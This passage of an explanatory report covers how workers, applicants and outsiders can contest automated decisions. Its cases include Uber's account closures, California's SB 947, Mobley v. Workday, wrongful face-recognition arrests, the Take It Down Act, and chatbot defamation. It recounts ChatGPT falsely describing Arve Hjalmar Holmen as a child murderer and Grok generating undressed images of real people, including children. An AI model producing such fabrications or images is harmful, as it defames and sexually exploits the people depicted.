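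The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by the lawyer Turner (2023). The risk team worked in Cracow, far from the drivers. WageIndicator notes that the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after blocking their accounts and then decided on the basis of those conversations. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's message to the fourth driver included specifics about the alleged conduct, but its messages to the other three did not.

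The value of requiring two people to agree depends on what they know. Suppose each reviewer would catch half of the software's mistakes, and either could prevent a closure. If they worked from different information, a quarter of the mistakes would get through. If both read the same log and never talked to the driver, they would probably miss many of the same mistakes, and closer to half would get through. Marta's doorstep photographs, for example, wouldn't affect the decision if neither reviewer asked her for them.

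The court also treated less serious decisions by Uber's and Ola's software as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud. Drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions. The companies could not withhold this information by calling it a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

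The court ordered Uber to hand over the personal data behind its decisions to close the drivers' accounts, so that the drivers could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. The order gave the drivers grounds for a further objection but did not itself reinstate them.

Uber was slow to provide even the information. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not properly explained the automated decisions to two of the drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber again cited trade secrets and said that people had reviewed the decisions. The judge called the failure serious and said Uber might be withholding the information deliberately.

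A year's delay at €4,000 a day would cost Uber about €1.5 million, which is a large sum for two drivers. But Uber's revenue in 2023 was more than $37 billion, so it could afford to wait if it thought its fraud rules were worth protecting.

The Dutch data-protection authority separately fined Uber over incidents in Europe between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had automatically suspended some drivers suspected of fraud, and that software had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber replied that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. The dispute is again about what the human reviewers did.

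### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who find work through apps. Several of its rules address problems that the Amsterdam drivers faced, and its rules on automated decisions generally cover the self-employed as well as employees.

A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also explain any significant decision that software made or supported, even if an employee approved it. Under the GDPR, such approval can remove the right to an explanation. If the platform closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority to handle the case.

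The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, such as changing the software or no longer using it.

If a court found that the 50-metre limit had led the platform to close Marta's account unlawfully, the platform would have to address the limit as well as reopen the account, at least if the limit would keep producing unlawful closures. This gives an individual appeal some influence over the rule, which the GDPR's legal rights mostly don't provide. But Marta would have to show that the closure violated a right, and a crude limit isn't automatically unlawful.

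The directive also bars platforms from dismissing workers for using these rights. If a worker presents facts suggesting that this happened, the platform has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. Courts can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, which should shorten disputes like the one over Uber's trade secrets.

A worker can normally rely on a directive against a private company only after it becomes national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on the countries listed with Haász (2026),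 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most of them live in countries that have missed the deadline for adopting the rules. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt them "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to court, but that takes time. Until her country acts, Marta has to rely on the GDPR and any existing national employment law.

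### California's SB 947

California's SB 947 takes a narrower approach for employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers private and public employers and a wide range of software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about people.

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which bars an employer from relying "solely" on such software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

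SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies". Suppose software ranks a warehouse worker in the slowest 5%, and her manager also reads a lukewarm comment from a supervisor before dismissing her. The employer could argue that the comment mattered as much as the ranking, so it had no duty to corroborate anything. Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier bill with the same wording, found no clear guidance on where "solely" ends and "primarily" begins. SB 947 also leaves that boundary unclear, as well as the one between relying primarily on software and merely considering it.

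The law partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once it is clear in a legal proceeding that an employer used software for the decision, the employer has to show that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This should help an investigator, but it does little for the warehouse worker if her employer decides that no notice is necessary and she never learns about the ranking.

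#### What counts as corroboration

The reviewer may use personnel files, examples of the employee's work, witness interviews or other supporting information, but may also use the data that produced the output. If Marta were an employee in California, a manager could open her location log, see that 11 deliveries did end more than 50 metres from the address, and consider the accusation corroborated without anyone having to look at her photographs or visit the tower block.

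The June 2026 version of the bill was stricter. It required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final wording saves employers work in clear cases, such as when a time clock confirms that someone missed a shift. It is a weak check when the data are accurate but the software's conclusion is wrong.

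#### What the employee receives

An employer that relied primarily on software for a decision must send the employee a separate notice in plain language when it tells them about the decision. In the notice, the employer must disclose that reliance, state that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, name someone the employee can contact for more information, and mention the ban on retaliation. On request, the employer must also provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the software used.

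A description of the data is less useful than a copy. "Location data from your last 140 deliveries" might be a fair description, but Marta would need the coordinates to show that the errors cluster around one building. Whether "meaningful" requires that much detail will depend on how the authorities and courts interpret the word.

SB 947 doesn't give the employee a right to appeal. The contact person has to be available for questions but doesn't need the power to reverse the decision, and the employer doesn't have to reconsider after hearing the employee's side. All the required human review happens before the employee learns of the decision. Of the five steps, the bill helps with the first two and provides someone to contact at the third, but it doesn't guarantee a hearing at the fourth.

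#### Enforcement

California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage and employment laws, can investigate and issue penalties of $500 per violation. A public prosecutor can also sue. These cases can lead to court orders, damages and penalties. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, also lists reinstatement as a possible remedy. Employees cannot bring their own lawsuits over violations.

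The commissioner can also order temporary relief that preserves the existing situation during an investigation. Like suspensive effect, this could keep someone in a job while the commissioner examines the case. But filing a complaint doesn't automatically stop a dismissal, so the employee has to persuade a busy office to grant the relief.

That office may be very busy. For the earlier bill, it estimated a minimum first-year cost of about $600,000, but said it would need more money if it received more than a few dozen complaints a year. Nearly 17 million Californians work for wages or salaries. If one in 100,000 complained each year, the office would receive about 170 complaints.

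#### Who is left out

SB 947 protects "employees". An earlier version protected "workers", including independent contractors, but lawmakers changed the word before passing the bill (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). In 2020, California voters let app companies treat most of their drivers as contractors, so many drivers who face automated account closures will probably have no rights under the law. They may still have rights under the state's privacy rules, which cover contractors from January 2027.

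A union can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement, if the agreement does so expressly and offers its own protection from management by software. A strong union could use the waiver to win the appeals procedure that the law lacks, but a weaker one might accept vaguely worded protections in return for a pay rise.

### The appeal that SB 7 lost

The bill's predecessor, SB 7, originally gave workers the right to appeal automated decisions. Assembly amendments removed that right, along with the rights to correct wrong data and sue employers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). The legislature passed the weaker bill in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it in October.

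| Provision | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the software is used | Yes, including to job applicants | No |
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |
| Review of dismissals that rely primarily on software | Consider other relevant information, if any | Corroborate the output or don't use it |
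| Access to one's own data | Copy of the latest 12 months | Description |
| Right to appeal or sue | No | No |

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that automated dismissals could harm workers. But he objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and thought customer ratings could help employers reward good work. He also wanted to see how well the privacy agency's new rules worked before adding others. In response, SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the restriction on ratings.

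SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 about outputs that a reviewer cannot corroborate. It requires the employer to drop them, whereas SB 7 required the reviewer to look for other information but apparently let the reviewer leave the result in place if there was none.

#### The arguments over both bills

Supporters wanted a person to be responsible for decisions that can end someone's livelihood. A coalition of unions and privacy groups cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with job applications, so its survey is weak evidence of the exact number, but even a much lower number would affect many people.

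Employers complained that the bills covered far too much software. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) estimated that SB 7 could cost up to $1 billion and pointed out that its definition included simple scheduling tools. The human-resources association SHRM supported human involvement in principle but opposed SB 947 because of the paperwork and the risk of lawsuits.

The cost estimate is a poor guide to SB 947 because the law no longer requires employers to notify everyone affected by a scheduling tool. It still defines software broadly, but its main duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. Employers can also avoid most of those duties by giving the software a smaller role in these decisions, which is partly what the law's supporters wanted.

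In objecting to SB 7, employers asked what would happen if a worker "corrected" every record of arriving late. A right to correct data does need a way to settle disagreements, such as letting both sides submit evidence to someone who didn't make the original decision. Lawmakers removed the right instead of adding such a procedure.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, called its signing a victory for working people. Annette Bernhardt, who directs research on technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, also called it a breakthrough, but told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there was much more to do.

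### Job applicants who never learn why

SB 947 does not cover job applicants, because an employer cannot discipline or dismiss someone it has not hired. A rejected applicant usually receives a message that gives no reason, and the employer may not know the reason either if it bought its screening software from another company.

Applicants can also tell very little from their own rejections about whether software discriminates, because detecting discrimination requires comparing pass rates between groups. Suppose a tool passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of equally qualified applicants over 40. It rejects 80 out of 100 older applicants, but would have rejected 70 if it had treated them like the younger group. Ten people have lost an interview because of their age, and none of the 80 can tell whether they are one of them.

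Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, tried to get such evidence through the courts. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software and been rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which he filed in federal court in California in 2023, he alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that the employers had handed part of the screening to its software. This matters to applicants for the same reason the *SCHUFA* ruling matters to borrowers in Europe. If only the employer were responsible, Mobley would have to sue more than 100 companies separately, and each suit would have only a small part of the evidence.

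In May 2025, the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Applicants have to opt in, so they need to find out about the case and remember where they applied. The approval was preliminary, so Workday can later argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint case.

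The case has established that a software supplier can't always end an applicant's lawsuit by arguing that the employer is responsible. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. To win, the applicants will still need evidence of how the software treated different groups.

California civil-rights rules that took effect in October 2025 protect applicants from discrimination by automated systems, according to the National Law Review. But a ban on discrimination helps only people who suspect it, as the applicant who exposed iTutorGroup's age filter did.

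A regulator can ask for the group figures without waiting for an applicant to suspect a problem. European data-protection authorities plan a coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. In these actions, authorities in different countries examine the same subject, often by sending organisations questionnaires or opening investigations, and then compare their findings. The 2027 action could find problems that no applicant could have reported, though an applicant rejected in 2026 may not benefit from the results.

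### Objecting to the system itself

Workers sometimes want to stop their employer from using a system at all. An individual appeal can't do this, but a works council or union may have the power to, especially before the system is in place.

#### Works councils

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a company. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

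This is one of the strongest forms of objection workers have anywhere, because the employer has to wait. The council can also negotiate the rule. At a delivery company, for example, it could accept location tracking but insist on a wider limit near tower blocks, or a phone call before any suspension.

However, the right does not cover every use of AI. A medical-technology company in Hamburg let its staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts and published guidelines for its use. The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop this and lost in January 2024. The employer couldn't see what staff typed or how long they used the accounts, so the court found no monitoring by the employer that would have required the council's agreement. The council's veto depended on such monitoring, even though it might have had good reasons to worry about how AI would change people's jobs.

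French works councils have a right to be consulted before an employer introduces new technology, and this right can delay a project. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of AI tools because the company had begun a pilot before finishing the consultation. The council had no veto, so the company could go ahead after the consultation even if the council still objected.

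For app workers, the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems. Representatives can use an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. This could give Marta's colleagues access to the figures on the 50-metre limit, but they would first need representatives, and people who work alone from their cars have trouble organising. To help, the directive requires platforms to let workers contact each other privately.

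Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* goes further and proposes a public register of every algorithm that affects how workers are managed. Each entry would explain the algorithm's purpose, how much each kind of data matters, and what authority human reviewers have. If a company has good reason to keep details confidential, a collective agreement could let only the union see them. This would sensibly address the worry that dishonest drivers would exploit a published limit.

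#### Strikes and collective agreements

Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI without any special legal right over technology. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, over AI as well as pay and staffing. The agreement that ended the strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from reducing a writer's pay or credit by treating AI-generated text as source material. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave a writer came from AI.

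The strike is a documented success, but it didn't stop studios from using AI. It also didn't settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts. The union only reserved its rights on that question. The writers also had unusually strong bargaining power. About 11,500 of them belonged to one union, studios couldn't easily replace them, and productions soon ran out of scripts. A few data-entry clerks whose employer is testing software that does their job would have much less bargaining power.

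Unions can also ask lawmakers to ban a use of AI so that members don't have to fight it at each workplace. On the same day as SB 947, Newsom signed bills that ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and its use to infer workers' emotions. After these laws take effect, an employee who objects to an emotion detector at work won't have to prove that it misjudged anyone.

#### Professional refusal

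Some workers can refuse to follow a system because their profession makes them responsible for the result. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recommends immediate treatment, but the nurse knows that the patient's high heart rate has another cause. If hospital policy requires her to follow every alert, she risks her job by acting on her own judgement.

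Another California law from September 2026, AB 1979, requires licensed health professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. The nurse could cite it when she rejects the recommendation, which would make it harder for the hospital to treat her refusal as disobedience. But the law concerns decisions about patients, so it would not clearly let her refuse to work in a ward that uses the software, or require the hospital to fix a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

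Most occupations have no such law. An employee who refuses to use a scheduling program she considers unfair may lose her job, so she usually needs the protection of a union agreement or of enough colleagues who refuse with her.

### Staff who object to what an AI company does

People who build AI systems can object to uses that will affect others. They understand the technology and may know about a contract before the public does, but they depend on the company for their income.

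#### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Google's employees have won one such dispute and lost another. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US military to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019.

In 2021, the Israeli government awarded Google and Amazon a cloud-computing contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. Employees who opposed it feared the technology would help the government harm Palestinians. Google said the contract was for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud, not for highly sensitive or classified military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

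The opponents signed letters and protested for years without ending the contract. In April 2024, some of them held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more soon after, about 50 in total according to the protest group No Tech for Apartheid. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work and prevented people from using its facilities. The group said some of those dismissed had only watched. Workers filed a complaint with the US labour board.

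Google could let its Maven contract expire, but its Nimbus contract ruled out withdrawal. Employees would have had a better chance of contesting Nimbus in a review before Google signed the contract, though nothing obliged the company to hold one.

US law generally protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions. Protection is less certain when they protest about whom their employer sells to, and employees who occupy an office can lose protection they might have kept by signing a petition. Staff who object to a contract on moral grounds therefore have fewer safe ways to act than staff who object to their hours.

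#### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It protects whistleblowers at these companies whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who reported a concern informed.

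The protection is narrow because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher who thinks a fraud model wrongly accuses delivery drivers would need to rely on other laws. The protection also covers only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people within the company who can supervise the employee or deal with the problem, not reports to journalists or outside safety evaluators.

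In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection under the general whistleblower directive since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it offers little to an employee who thinks a lawful system is unwise.

Companies can also discourage criticism through contracts. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. This meant that people with the most direct knowledge of the company's safety work faced a large financial penalty for discussing it. OpenAI later apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

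#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

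The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

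Both accounts could be partly true. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling information about unreleased models, which competitors or hackers could exploit. A researcher could also share too much while doing an assigned job in good faith. But a company can also use a broad confidentiality policy as a pretext for removing critics. To tell these possibilities apart, an independent investigator would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information.

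The case also shows that it matters whom a researcher tells. An outside evaluator is often best able to judge whether a safety concern is serious, but SB 53 does not protect a disclosure just because it was made to an outside evaluator. Unless a company gives its researchers clear written permission for such conversations, they have to guess which technical details they may discuss, and they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

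## What can people do who have no dealings with the deployer?

Marta's neighbour, whose address now carries a fraud warning in the drivers' app, is in a worse position to object than any user or worker. The platform sends notices to customers and drivers, and the neighbour is neither. The neighbour has no account to log in to, no contract to enforce, and no order number to enter on the complaint form. Even if the neighbour notices that drivers have become suspicious, it may be hard to tell which company to complain to, because several deliver to the street and they may all buy the same fraud model.

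In Europe, the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data an organisation holds, even if they aren't a customer. The neighbour could therefore send each company an access request, but few people would do that on a hunch.

American courts may not let an outsider sue. A federal court requires standing, which means the person must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 claim damages for the false flag, because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same error on file, but the court saw no concrete harm in a record that no business had received. The neighbour would have to argue that showing the warning to drivers was a concrete harm.

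### A false face match in Detroit

In October 2018, someone stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police used software to compare a poor image from the security camera with a database of photographs, and it returned an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams, who lived in a suburb. A Detroit detective put the picture in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the theft only on the recording.

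Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He held the camera image next to his face to show that it was someone else. He learned about the software when a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. He later found a video he had posted from his car at about the time of the theft.

The line-up depended on the face search, so it wasn't the independent second check it appeared to be. A face search picks out people who resemble the thief. Suppose one innocent person in a million looks similar enough to produce a false match, and the database holds 10 million photographs. The search will return about ten innocent people, even if the thief's picture isn't there. A witness who sees one of those ten beside five less similar faces will probably choose the lookalike too.

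Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, and in 2021 Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. Despite the lawsuit, in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking after another false match.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up based only on one. The police also had to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement until mid-2028. The settlement therefore changed the rules for other people too, but only in Detroit.

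A written rule may not be enough. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. According to his complaint, police policy in Florence, Kentucky, already treated a face recognition match as no more than a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he accuses a detective of relying on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

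On 6 November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's suit continue, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. If other courts agree, detectives will have a personal reason to check a match before acting on it.

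Such suits come after the harm is done. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million.

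CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The true number may be higher, because a suspect can challenge a match only after learning of it, and Williams learned of his from a stray remark.

### A sexual deepfake

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, then 14, took a picture of her from Instagram, used an AI app to make it look like a nude photograph, and spread it on Snapchat. He did the same to several of her friends in Aledo, Texas. Her mother spent about nine months asking Snapchat to remove the images. The company removed them after US Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened, much as Meta restored some accounts after a journalist called.

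Berry campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

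The person in the image, or someone they authorise, can make the request without an account. The request must be in writing, with a signature (an electronic one is enough) and contact details. It must also identify the image, include information to help the platform find it, and state in good faith that the person in the image did not consent to its publication.

If the platform misses the deadline, the person can report it to the Federal Trade Commission on a dedicated website, according to the commission's advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The commission can seek penalties, but the Act does not let the person sue the platform. As with Colorado's AI law, if a platform ignores a request, the person depends on a regulator choosing to pursue the case.

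On 20 May 2026, the day after the duty began, Newsroom America reported that the commission had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters show that the commission is paying attention, but not how often platforms meet the deadline or how many lawful images platforms remove by mistake.

#### Wrongful takedowns

Before the Act passed, free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use it against lawful material. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 requests a month and 3% of them target lawful images, such as a news photograph or a picture that an adult performer published herself. The platform could investigate each request within 48 hours and risk a large penalty for every wrong refusal. Or it could remove everything, including the 600 lawful images, at no legal risk, because the Act protects removals made in good faith.

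US copyright law has a similar removal procedure, but it lets the person who posted the material reply and penalises those who knowingly misrepresent a claim. The Take It Down Act's removal procedure has neither safeguard. If a platform removes a person's lawful picture, that person therefore depends, like other American users, on whatever appeal the platform offers.

Fast removal is still the right starting point, since a deepfake can spread through a school in an afternoon. But the platform could take the image down at once and then hear from the person who posted it, which would do victims very little harm.

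#### Objecting to the image generator

A removal request covers one image and its copies. If someone generates another image from the same photograph, the victim has to find it and file a new request. The software that made both images stays available.

This became a large problem around the end of 2025, when Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, would make images of real people, including children, undressed or in bikinis. Techdirt reports that people are suing xAI, arguing that it is liable for the images. Musk had said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences", and in July 2026 the company sued one of its users. The dispute over who is responsible resembles the one between Workday and its customers, but here a victim can easily name xAI and may not know which user typed the request.

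Minnesota has tried to ban "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and has no sympathy for such apps, thinks the company is right that the ban is far too broad. If the court agrees, victims in Minnesota will lose a rule against the tools, and lawmakers will have to write a narrower one.

### False statements by a chatbot

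Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of it had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and got the age gap between them roughly right. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that somebody could read the story and believe it.

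He found out because he was using ChatGPT himself. Most people would not find out. Suppose one in 200 answers about a man falsely describes him as a murderer, and 2,000 people ask about him in a year. About ten of them will read the false claim, but if he tests the chatbot 20 times, he has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Only the company's logs could show who received the false answer.

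Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) called a "template-answer". In March 2025, the group then complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority, citing the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct false personal data. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

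OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that the newer one is more accurate because it searches the web. ChatGPT also displays a warning that it can make mistakes, but according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb's lawyer did not consider a small disclaimer an excuse for spreading false information. The group conceded that Holmen's other searches that day might have influenced the answer, and said it could not find out more because OpenAI does not answer access requests.

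Correcting a false claim is technically difficult because a language model calculates which words are likely to come next, and it may hold no entry calling Holmen a murderer that anyone could edit. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when noyb complained earlier about a wrong birth date, OpenAI said it could only block the date, not correct it. Blocking prevents the harm but can also hide accurate answers about the person, or about others with the same name. Web search helps when reliable pages about the person exist, but for a private person there may be none.

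The group had tried to keep the case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office was mainly a sales office with no real power over the model. It also accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies "by inaction". The Irish regulator took the lead anyway. noyb's case page lists no event after June 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint. The complaint about the birth date also went from Austria to Ireland, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

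#### Suing for defamation

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, went to court after ChatGPT made up a claim that he had embezzled money. A journalist had asked it to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The journalist knew how the chatbot tended to behave and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's repeated warnings. It found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its industry, or that it had acted with "actual malice", the test for public figures, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT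 Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The case was too weak to settle much for someone like Holmen. A private person in the United States usually has to prove only negligence, and he might lose a job if a reader believed the story. But the court's argument about the industry standard could make stronger claims harder to win because, as Goldman points out, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that standard.

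Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the argument about disclaimers to weaken as people come to trust chatbots more. An English claimant would also have to show serious harm to their reputation. Answers vary from one user to the next, so it is hard to prove how many people saw the false one.

Later plaintiffs have got further. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his suit against Google over AI answers that allegedly accused him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge relied on ordinary defamation law and postponed the new questions about AI.

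James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the summaries said he was serving a life sentence, and that false claims continued into September 2026, long after he had told the company. A judge let part of the case go ahead that month. If Keene can prove that he warned Google, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the errors.

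A Munich court has gone further than any of these rulings. It decided that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own words, so Google is liable when they are false (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. Google disputes the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court's reasoning would help outsiders, because they would not have to find the author of a web page that had supposedly made the claim first.

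Anyone in Holmen's position should save the answer with its date, write to the company, and look for people who saw the same thing. Walters had not asked for a retraction or suffered any damage. Keene's warning may turn out to be his best evidence.

### A data centre behind non-disclosure agreements

People can also object to the buildings that AI runs in. In 2024, the infrastructure company Diode Ventures wanted to build a data centre worth about $1.5 billion near Peculiar, the Missouri town with the non-disclosure agreements. Residents worried about noise, electricity, water and the value of their homes. They organised and filled the town's meetings. In October 2024, the board of aldermen changed the town's zoning rules so that they no longer allowed data centres, which ended the project.

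The residents had two advantages that Williams and Holmen lacked. They could object before any harm occurred, because the company needed a public decision before it could build, and the people who made that decision were answerable to them at the next election. Requiring a decision before construction is close to suspensive effect, although zoning law wasn't designed with AI in mind.

The secrecy left them less time to respond. If a council negotiates for nine months and publishes the plans three weeks before the vote, residents have three weeks to find somebody who can check the noise and water figures. A company has a fair reason for secrecy while it is buying land, since sellers would raise their prices if they knew, but that reason no longer applies once the company controls the land and applies for permission.

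A local victory can also be incomplete. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed similar agreements about a data centre known as Project Blue. The county approved a land sale in June 2025, before residents learned that Amazon's cloud division was the expected customer. That August, the city council voted unanimously against bringing the site into the city, a step that would have given it city water. The companies changed the cooling system to use much less water and went ahead with the project outside the city limits. State regulators approved the power contract in December.

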